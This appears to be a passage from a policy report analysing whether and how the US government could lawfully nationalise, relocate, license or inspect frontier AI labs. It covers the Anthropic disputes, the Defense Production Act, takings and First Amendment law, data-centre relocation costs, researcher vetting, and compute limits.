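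Ackerman also accuses Anthropic of wanting to let AI kill up to 50 people before regulators can intervene, but this misreads the company's draft bill. The figure is the threshold for special rules on catastrophes, as in California's SB 53, and ordinary laws against causing death still apply below it.

Public ownership would also have changed the Pentagon dispute. Ackerman objects to AI companies becoming part of the security state, but Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons only because the government did not own the company. A publicly owned lab could refuse only if Congress wrote the restriction into law or the president agreed.

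People with very different politics have raised the possibility of nationalising AI labs. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has remarked that the labs invite nationalisation. When a company compares its product to a catastrophic weapon and then tells the government how it may use that product, people wonder why the company should own it. Schneier on Security instead argues for turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors reject them.

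### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees frontier AI largely as a security matter. Yet the task force requires developers only to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which is closer to financial regulation than to nationalisation.

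This at least applies to every frontier developer, whereas the Pentagon and the Commerce Department each singled out one. It also covers the companies' safety practices, which neither earlier action did. An intelligence-led body could help counter foreign spying because it knows things the labs don't, but it would need independent scientists to judge whether a model was safe.

### Retaliation, silence and departures

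The main objection to treating companies as threats is that officials can use the label to punish critics. Lin found that this happened in the Pentagon case. The evidence that the June order was retaliation is weaker. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, since Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex". But the Commerce Department had a specific technical report, worked with Anthropic on a solution, and lifted the order in under three weeks. A neutral procedure would have helped the government too, by making the accusation of retaliation harder to believe.

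Punishing one company can also silence others. Thirty-eight AI workers told the California court that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. The government answered that Anthropic was still speaking freely and had become more valuable. Lin thought this showed only that her earlier order had protected the company. Fear did not stop the debate. AI workers published *Pacing the Frontier* in July, after both actions, though many signed anonymously.

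Silence from companies would be especially harmful to safety because the government depends on them to admit when their filters fail or their models misbehave. If an admission can lead to a shutdown or the loss of every military customer, managers have a reason to investigate less and write less down.

Researchers might also leave. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models their company had built. Harris and Harris heard that the labs rely heavily on researchers born abroad, though many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, whom American export rules generally do not treat as foreign. The order lasted eighteen days, which was probably too short to make many of the others leave. A lasting ban would be more likely to, because researchers who cannot use the newest model can do little work on it, including safety work.

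## Could a government lawfully impose these measures?

The two actions against Anthropic relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes, and a court found much of the Pentagon's conduct unlawful. A government that wanted to reorganise the whole industry would need a stronger legal basis. How strong depends on what it orders, so this section considers three hypothetical orders under American law, which governs most of the frontier labs.

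A site order would forbid training above a set amount of compute outside a federal site. A publication order would make labs publish all their frontier research, though not their model weights. An examiner order would let government examiners enter a lab at any time and look at whatever they wanted. Congress could probably limit such training to a federal site and put examiners in the labs with a carefully written statute. Forcing labs to publish all their frontier research would be much harder, and no ordinary law could lock employees inside a site.

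### What a president could order alone

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do this without authorisation from Congress. Judges still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* discusses the case because the government has begun buying stakes in companies again.

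A president who seized a lab today would be in nearly the weakest legal position. The original Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Another law still lets the president take over a factory that refuses military orders, but training a large model is not such a refusal.

The remaining powers in the Defense Production Act are broad. Title I lets the president put defence contracts ahead of others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how officials might use these powers to create a partial licensing system. They could allocate chips only to companies that met their conditions, or order the others to prioritise different work. The memo calls this unprecedentedly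 aggressive, and notes that nobody has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government could use the Defense Production Act this way. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that Congress designed the act to increase supplies for defence, not to restrict a technology, and that relying on it would be too risky. The Institute for Law & AI considered a similar argument for using the act and found it legally dubious. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the wording arguably favoured the government if it only wanted an existing product on new terms, but saw a weaker case for making a company build something new. A site order fits neither situation, because the government would be telling a company to stop making something.

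Judges have also become reluctant to find large powers in general wording. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate imports in an emergency, did not authorise tariffs. Only three of them relied on the doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*), but the other three also rejected such a broad reading of the text. A president who moved frontier AI onto federal land would be asking the courts for a similarly broad reading.

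The Defense Production Act may soon be unavailable anyway. A stopgap budget law extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, approved 41–0 by a House committee, that would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Some critics want tighter limits. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that stretching the act endangers its legitimate use in real crises.

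Existing law supports examiners better than it supports the other measures. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand records and inspect premises when this helps to administer the act, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it. But officials have mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence industries. Permanent examiners who judged whether a lab's models were safe would go well beyond that.

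The emergency powers law from the tariff case applies only to dealings that involve a foreign country or national, and only when the emergency comes largely from abroad. A president could perhaps use it to make a lab pass a safety evaluation before selling to foreign customers, but not to stop an American company from training a model in Texas for American users. A 1934 communications law lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency. The institute thinks this law could conceivably cover data centres but doubts that any president will use it that way.

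Export controls can restrict more of what happens inside a lab, and in June they affected Anthropic's foreign employees. They don't stop Americans from training a model in the United States, and they generally don't apply to anything already published. A publication order would therefore prevent the government from using export controls, its main legal tool for keeping the research from China.

The president may also attach conditions to federal contracts if those conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The institute expects courts to accept conditions on AI safety. A lab might then let examiners in to keep its federal customers, but it could give up the contracts if it cared more about reaching superintelligence first.

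### What Congress would have to write

Congress has put a technology under government control before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material and barred private companies from producing it for themselves. It promised compensation to anyone who lost such material. A site order could work similarly, with large training runs in place of plutonium production. But hardly any private nuclear industry existed to object in 1946, while AI companies already have investors, customers and products that depend on regular training. By 1954, Congress was also letting companies own reactors.

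The act also treats nuclear weapon designs as "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of them, even a private scientist working without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Mark and Scher think this is a ready precedent for classifying AI research, but admit that enforcement would be harder because people can work on AI with a personal computer. The secrets would also be harder to define than those of bomb design, which is a narrow subject. A method for training a superintelligence might also improve a spam filter, so thousands of programmers could break a broad secrecy law without knowing it.

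The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a milder law that already covers single inventions. It lets the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national security. Officials must review the order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. In recent years about 6,000 orders have been in force. However, the act would cover few algorithmic secrets, because it applies only when someone files for a patent. Labs rarely want to patent their methods, since a patent makes the invention public. They often can't patent them anyway, because American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas.

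A site order would also need a definition of training that companies could follow and courts could enforce. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list awkward cases. A lab may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run. It may also use a large model to find a better design for a small one, whose own training then falls below the limit. The law would have to specify whether each of these counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever the size of a particular model. A site order written this way would be harder to evade but would also force much harmless research onto the site.

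The agency enforcing the law would need permission to make rules quickly. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more to review the final version. These steps can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that models can complete would more than double in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps. That would be reasonable for updating a threshold but riskier for deciding who may work in the industry, because the comment period lets companies and outside scientists point out mistakes.

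### What the government would have to pay for

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, but this seldom blocks a federal measure outright. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court refused to suspend a federal law because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. The main question for the three orders is therefore how much compensation the government would owe.

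A government might not have to compensate labs for a site order. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines it considered non-essential, to free their miners and equipment for more useful work. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the owners were not owed compensation, because the government had restricted what they did with the mines without taking them over. Likewise, a lab that could no longer train large models at its own data centre would still own the chips and could use them for inference.

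The comparison is weaker in peacetime. Courts would also consider how much value the lab had lost and what it could reasonably have expected when it invested. If officials moved the chips to the federal site and took control of them, the government would almost certainly have to pay.

Compulsory publication would cost far more. *Monsanto* established that trade secrets count as property, and publishing a secret destroys it because competitors can then use it freely. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, found only one case in which a court struck down a whole law for taking trade secrets. That case was *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which tobacco companies defeated a Massachusetts law that would have revealed their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, so the precedent offers little guidance.

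In the first AI case of this kind, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that such general information would reveal any secret. xAI has appealed. The government could not defend a publication order in the same way, because the purpose of such an order is to reveal secrets.

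Congress could instead require a licence for frontier training and warn applicants that they must publish their future research as a condition of the licence. In *Monsanto*, the government had to pay only for data the company submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. Companies that applied later, without that guarantee, had accepted the risk of disclosure in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. Musser reports that some scholars think such a licence condition would defeat a claim for compensation, while others think the government cannot make a company give up property in return for permission to do business.

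The Supreme Court took up this question in 2015, when it held that the government owed farmers money for raisins it had taken from them. The government cited *Monsanto*, but the Court distinguished that case because raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide. The government would have to persuade the Court that frontier AI is more like the pesticide than the raisins. Even then, it would probably have to pay for secrets that labs had developed before the law. Musser recommends letting arbitrators set the price, as the pesticide law did, partly because this makes courts less likely to strike down the whole scheme.

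Sending examiners into a building raises a different property question. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto it for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court exempted reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a licence, citing those for drugs, pesticides and nuclear material as examples.

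Training frontier AI does not require a federal licence, so if Congress creates examiners for AI developers, it would be wise to create a licence too. Licensed nuclear plants must give resident inspectors free office space. Examiners would learn trade secrets, but federal officials who reveal them without permission commit a crime, so the secrets would keep most of their value to the company.

### Secrecy and computer code

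A government that built a federal site would probably want to keep the site's research secret, but the First Amendment makes it very hard to forbid publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, and Mark and Scher expect courts to apply that standard to AI research.

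The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge in Wisconsin relied on the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the act's secrecy rules are constitutional.

The judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated anything comparable. The incidents of 2026 gave the government better evidence, but the break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than a hydrogen bomb could. Courts would be much more likely to uphold a ban on publishing a specific recipe for an engineered virus than one on publishing frontier research in general.

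Some AI research is computer code, which courts have partly treated as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption software, reasoning that such code communicates ideas because researchers read and discuss it. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling is therefore not binding, though a different appeals court took a similar view of code in 2000.

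Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because people don't use those billions of numbers to explain ideas to each other.

A limit on compute is easier to defend than a secrecy rule. Researchers could still write, discuss and publish any code, and the government would restrict only the scale at which they ran it. Courts are more lenient towards rules that don't depend on what people say, and since *Bernstein* they have repeatedly upheld restrictions on what software does.

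On the other side, some scholars argue that training a model involves editorial choices, as editing a newspaper does. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some content-selection algorithms are protected expression, although Rozenshtein notes that several justices questioned how broadly this protection applies. The argument would help a lab resist an order about what its model may say more than one about where to train it.

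### Ordering a lab to publish

The First Amendment also protects people from having to speak. Courts allow compulsory disclosure most readily when a company has to give plain facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require such facts in advertising if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply this lenient test to notices about abortion that California had required clinics to display. When that test doesn't apply, the government generally has to show that a rule serves an important purpose and demands no more speech than necessary.

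A requirement to publish the results of standard safety tests might pass the lenient test. An order to publish all frontier research probably would not, because a lab's records also contain opinions, such as what researchers think went wrong in an experiment or whether they trust a new model. In 2024 a federal appeals court ordered the suspension of a California rule that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have forced them to take positions on contested subjects.

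The government could reply that computer logs and training settings are business records, not opinions, and that the public needs them to judge a serious danger. It would have a good case for requiring the release of those records. But lawyers for the labs could also cite *Bernstein*, which treated code as speech when the government tried to suppress it, and argue that the same should hold when the government forces its disclosure.

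A narrower order, such as the safety quota that Lifland and colleagues propose, would therefore be legally safer. The government could argue that it had considered the burden and was asking only for what outsiders needed, an argument it could not make for total research transparency.

### Do examiners need a warrant?

Government inspectors normally need a warrant to enter a business without consent. A judge can issue one without evidence of a crime if the inspection follows a reasonable general plan. The Supreme Court makes an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because they pose no obvious danger to the public.

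Frontier AI has little history of regulation, which weakens the legal case for inspections, but it is easier to argue that AI endangers the public than it was to argue that hotels did. The government would still need a law that limited where inspectors could go and what they could look at. An order that let them in at any time to see anything would be the easiest to challenge.

Congress could fix most of this by writing limits on inspections into the licence. The licence could list the rooms, computer logs and models that examiners may inspect, and let a lab ask a judge to review an unusual demand before complying. These limits would hardly hinder examiners who work in the building every day, since they would rarely need a surprise search. They would also make it harder for officials to use inspections to punish a critic, a realistic worry after the California ruling on Anthropic.

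### Could anyone keep researchers on a site?

A contract could offer researchers at a sealed site a large bonus that they would forfeit if they left within two years, but it could not authorise guards to stop them from leaving. American courts do not force people to carry out a promise to work for someone. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has also struck down state laws that punished workers for quitting, because they amounted to forced labour, which the Thirteenth Amendment bans. An old exception allowed the authorities to return deserting merchant sailors to their ships, but Congress abolished imprisonment for such deserters in 1915.

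Congress could try to authorise detention by statute, which a 1971 law requires before the government can detain citizens. The courts would probably reject such a statute. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the Supreme Court ordered the release of a Japanese American woman whom the government was still holding although it admitted she was loyal. The Court based its ruling on what Congress had authorised, but researchers who had done nothing wrong could use the same basic argument. Mark and Scher also list travel between states among the fundamental rights, which the government may restrict only for a compelling reason.

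The military is the main exception, because soldiers cannot resign. Congress authorised a special draft of doctors in 1950, and it might be able to draft AI researchers in the same way and station them at a closed base. A draft is probably the only lawful way to hold unwilling staff at a site for years, but it would be an extraordinary measure to impose on a civilian industry.

The government has much more freedom to control what researchers say after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let it take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had broken a signed promise to submit the manuscript for review. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. Researchers at a federal site could sign similar lifelong agreements.

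It would be harder to stop the site's workers from joining a rival. California, where most leading American labs are headquartered, generally does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, although Congress could override the state's rule for people with access to classified work. A site with a checkpoint and signed secrecy agreements is probably lawful, but a sealed site is lawful only if everyone inside remains free to leave.

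### The European Union and China

The EU could not easily create a secure site itself, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. A member state could nationalise a lab or confine training to one place, but courts would ask whether a milder measure would be enough, and would weigh the owners' property rights and researchers' freedom. The Euratom treaty of 1957 is a strong nuclear precedent for Europe. It gives a European body ownership of special fissile materials and gives its inspectors access at all times to relevant places, data and people. The AI Act's powers to demand documents and test models are much narrower, so resident examiners would need a new law. EU rules on trade secrets allow disclosures that another law requires in the public interest, but an order to publish everything would be hard to defend as proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights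 prohibits forced labour and arbitrary detention, so a sealed site would raise much the same objections as in the United States.

China's government faces few comparable limits. Its state secrets law covers science and technology. People who handle secrets need permission to go abroad and face restrictions for a time after they leave their jobs. Its intelligence law requires companies and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. Companies cannot ask a Chinese court to strike down a law as unconstitutional. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as a question of who has custody of a frontier system, who may use it and who decides on its release. By that measure, Beijing could nationalise a lab without formally buying or confiscating it. An order to publish research would be the hardest to fit into Chinese law, because the government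 would have to exempt the labs from its secrecy rules.

### Which order is most exposed?

The table assumes that Congress has passed the best statute it could realistically write for each American order. Without a new statute, the site and publication orders would probably fail the first test.

| Test | Site order | Publication order | Examiner order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing authority | Weak; depends on stretching the Defense Production Act | Almost none | Partial, through section 705 or federal contracts |
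| Property | Low cost if labs keep their chips; high if the government takes them | Very high cost for existing secrets; disputed for future ones | Low cost if access comes with a licence |
| Speech | Limit on compute defensible; broad secrecy probably not | Serious problem, worst for opinions and unpublished code | Small, unless officials target critics |
| Liberty and privacy | Researchers must be free to leave | Few problems | Needs limits on searches, or a warrant |
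| Overall exposure | Medium; very high for a sealed site | Highest | Lowest |

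## Could the labs, the chips and the researchers be moved and kept in place?

Even with a lawful site order, the government would need a place to house the chips, and researchers would have to be willing to work there. Moving the chips that labs use today would waste a lot of money. Requiring companies to put their next development centres at designated sites would be easier, since they add so much capacity every year. Researchers would be harder to move, and it would be harder still to stop people from doing the same work elsewhere.

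### How much there is to move

In June, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing at about $670 billion for 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP. That figure was out of date by the end of October, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend up to $740 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, expected to add up to $88 billion. Five large companies have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

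The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The ranking's capacity figures are estimates, and about a fifth of them are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

Epoch AI tracks 99 large sites, most of them in the United States. Together they can draw 20.4 gigawatts (GW), including cooling, which is almost twice New York City's peak demand. But according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis, the sites tracked in March held only 26% of the world's AI compute, so a government that moved all of them would have left the other 74% where it was.

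### What it would take to move Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the second-largest site. SpaceX's AI business owns it and shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that its hardware can draw 946 MW, that it cost $35.8 billion, and that its chips are equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of AI computing power. The construction phases together include about 440,000 actual processors. At 40% of their theoretical speed, a realistic rate for training, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under three days.

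If the government ordered all of this moved to a new site, the site would need between 1.1 and 1.4 GW of power, including cooling and other overheads. The owner could reuse the chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's cost. If its share is 70%, the new buildings, power and cooling would cost about $11 billion.

The chips would also earn nothing while they were in transit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW centre with recent chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, a centre the size of Colossus 2 would bring in almost $1.9 billion a month. If packing, moving and reinstalling everything took three months, the whole move would cost about $16 billion, nearly half the original centre's cost. Repeating this for all 99 tracked sites would cost roughly $270 billion.

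A typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, not counting the time to find land and get planning permission. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site at Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Builders began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had the first chips running by October, about eight months later. The site reached its present size in June 2026.

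They saved time by starting next to an existing building and generating their own electricity with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The company answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

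Congress could exempt a federal site from some permits, but that would not end the shortage of critical components, many of which Harris and Harris found were on back-order for years. The people they consulted agreed that a site this size would be impossible to hide from China. Intelligence specialists also advised against splitting it between campuses in different states, because the cables linking the campuses would be too easy to attack.

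### Moving only development

Most of these problems are smaller if inference stays where it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run in about 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, that would take about 2.1 GW, a little less than the planned final capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Five labs with a site this large each would need over 10 GW in total, plus more for experiments.

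Companies are already planning for this much power. SpaceX alone is aiming for about 13 GW in 2027, and Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel think it can succeed (*Elon Is Doing It Again*, 2026). They had found 3.6 GW under construction by November, so most of the 13 GW is still a plan.

The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues for two years, the largest site will be about eleven times as large as today's. The government could therefore designate some of the sites companies are about to build, require new development to happen there from 2029, and leave the older centres to serve users. Hardly any chips would have to move. But the government would have to set the security rules before construction started, and labs would go on developing models in less secure buildings until 2029.

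The third possibility is to license existing centres where they stand.

| Option | Cost and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Move everything | Hundreds of billions of dollars; two years or more | Interrupts services that people use every day |
| Move only development | Modest if the sites are new ones that companies would have built anyway; about two years | Little extra protection in the meantime |
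| License existing centres | Mostly inspectors and monitoring equipment; could begin within months | Buildings may never resist a determined state |

A licence would suit a government that mainly wants to know what companies are training. It would do less to prevent theft, because the teams Harris and Harris consulted doubted that anyone could upgrade an existing centre to the highest level of security. Researchers would also keep working in ordinary city offices.

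### Would the researchers come?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of how many people worldwide matter to frontier research. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer. If 20,000 researchers moved to one place and each brought one relative, they would need a town for 40,000 people, plus teachers, doctors and guards.

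Harris and Harris expect some researchers to refuse to move, because they are used to living in cities like San Francisco and would dislike close surveillance. But they suspect that many of the best researchers would still go, because those researchers see their work as a calling and would hate to be left behind. During an earlier investigation, a lab researcher took one of the Harrises aside and urged them to recommend nationalisation.

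These impressions come from conversations, not from a survey of researchers who had been offered a contract. The fear of being left behind also depends on what the site is for. A researcher might accept confinement to help build superintelligence first, but be less willing to accept it at a site meant to slow the work down. A site focused on safety would attract different people, and probably fewer of those who are best at making models more capable.

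Clearances could take longer than construction. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for its facility clearance. If officials cleared 500 researchers a month, clearing 20,000 would take more than three years. An expert told Harris and Harris that the ordinary process can overlook a criminal record when someone moves across the country. Harris and Harris prefer private checks, and propose that the president sign an order recognising the results and letting labs dismiss people who fail.

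Foreign-born researchers, who may be more than half the total, would face the most difficulty. Harris and Harris heard from a senior researcher that a "pretty high portion" of lab staff are Chinese nationals, and they describe how the Chinese government pressures people through relatives in China. A researcher who had lived in California for ten years might therefore fail the vetting because of a parent in Shanghai. Harris and Harris would expand the Limited Access Authorization programme, through which American national laboratories already hire foreigners. They admit that a project would have to decide what to do with people who fail, but part of their answer is blacked out in the published report.

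Automation could make a closed site more practical. If AI systems do most of the research by the time the site opens, a lab might need to move only a few hundred people to supervise them, and it would matter less whether its other researchers agreed to go. But people who stayed behind could use AI to continue the same research, so the government would have more to check outside the site.

### What would be forbidden elsewhere?

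An order confining AI research to isolated sites would have to define which research it covers. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a draft treaty that allows some AI research under monitoring and bans other kinds. The ban would focus on research likely to make frontier models more capable. It might also cover the design of better AI chips and methods for training one model on many scattered computers, since those methods would help people avoid inspectors.

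Scher deliberately leaves open exactly what the ban would cover. As with a broad secrecy law, people could break it without knowing, for example if a method for training a small medical model later improved a frontier model. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, but concedes that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

The government could define frontier research by a list of topics, but the list would soon be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research, and this rule would be clearer. It would cover the big labs but miss a small group with a good idea and little money.

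### How would the government check?

Scher describes 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban. They are meant for an international agreement, but most would be easier to use within one country, where the police and courts already have authority. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
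| Known labs and researchers | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitored work computers |
| Known chips | 5 | Checks on training code and on what people ask models to do |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Better security for weights, methods and data |

Labs could keep their city offices for permitted work if an AI system read all their code and reported to inspectors only whether the code broke the rules. The inspectors would then not learn the labs' other secrets. At least five employees from different divisions might also have to sign regular statements that no banned work was going on. Signatures are easy to collect, but Scher doubts that they would stop a competent cheat.

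Scher relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Similar rewards could give researchers a reason to report forbidden projects.

Inspectors could also check the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it tried to use it in a large, monitored data centre. This may be one of the most useful checks on the list because it works even when inspectors have missed the original research.

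Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Researchers can test many ideas, or run an existing model, with relatively few chips. Once models can do AI research, a secret project will still need chips but not rare experts who might talk. Models or their users could also disguise the research to get it past automated filters. Regulators could allow only models that can't do AI research, but no test can yet show that a model lacks an ability.

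Scher guesses that a credibly enforced ban would reduce the total effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. Scher is also unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify.

Scher also warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression. Searching the computers of anyone with the right skills is a much broader power than monitoring the staff of a few licensed labs, and American courts would normally require a warrant for such searches.

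### How better methods erode a compute limit

A compute limit is easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, but it weakens as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, plausibly every 5 to 14 months. The price of using AI is a poor measure of this trend because it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies.

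The table shows how many times more compute the original methods would have needed to match the best model that a fixed limit allows.

| Compute needed halves every | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 8 times | 180 times |
| 5 months | 28 times | 4,100 times |

At the middle rate, a government that started with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to reduce it to about 5.5 × 10^23 after five years to keep the same abilities out of reach. A training run at the original limit would occupy roughly 32,000 H100s for three months, while one at the reduced limit would need about 180 for the same period, few enough to fit in a university's machine room. The government would have to inspect many more places each time it lowered the limit.

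These rates may not last. Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023, before AI systems did much of the labs' research, so today's rate could be faster. A research ban could make it much slower. If a ban stretched the halving time from eight months to 80, the computing power needed for a given level of performance would fall by less than half in five years, and the limit would stay effective for longer. This is why Scher wants to restrict both chips and research.

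### Could a small team make the next breakthrough?

Steven Byrnes expects the most important discoveries to come from people experimenting with small models. Scher cites some support for this from Barnett, who in 2025 examined the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods took less than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP limit, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

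However, experienced developers report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of several of the most important methods depended on the scale of training. A small team may therefore have a good idea but be unable to distinguish it from bad ones.

Barnett's figure covers only methods that large companies had already chosen to use, so it doesn't settle the question. It leaves out the failed ideas and the large training runs that showed which ideas were worth keeping. Small teams can clearly invent useful parts of a frontier model, but it is much less certain that they could assemble and test a whole one on their own. Nobody outside the labs knows how much a shortage of compute slows research there, and researchers who have tried to estimate this disagree.

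Scher thinks academics with few resources would make progress slowly, if at all, unless they found a completely new approach. If that approach worked on modest hardware from the start, the government would have to rely on informants and on researchers' willingness to obey the law.

### What the public, the White House and the companies want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

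Labow reports no survey question about confining research to designated sites or making it public. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might support either idea, or might only want help for workers who lose their jobs. Trust in politicians to manage a large programme is also low, since 39% said neither party would do a good job on AI.

In a Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71% of adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. A designated site would have to be in someone's area, so it could face similar opposition. It would also be a target for spies and saboteurs.

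Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might take the lead, but that slightly fewer than half of the adults polled considered competition with China a high priority. A secret national project to beat China might fit Trump's position better than a site meant to slow research.

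Leaders of frontier labs have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but the measures Amodei has listed would not require anyone to move. The labs' data centre partners would have strong reasons to object to relocation. In the third quarter, four of the five big spenders that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers spent more cash on investment than their operations brought in, and companies are increasingly borrowing to build. An order to shut down working data centres could leave them with debts and no income to pay them. Licensing would let existing centres keep earning, so it would probably meet the least resistance.

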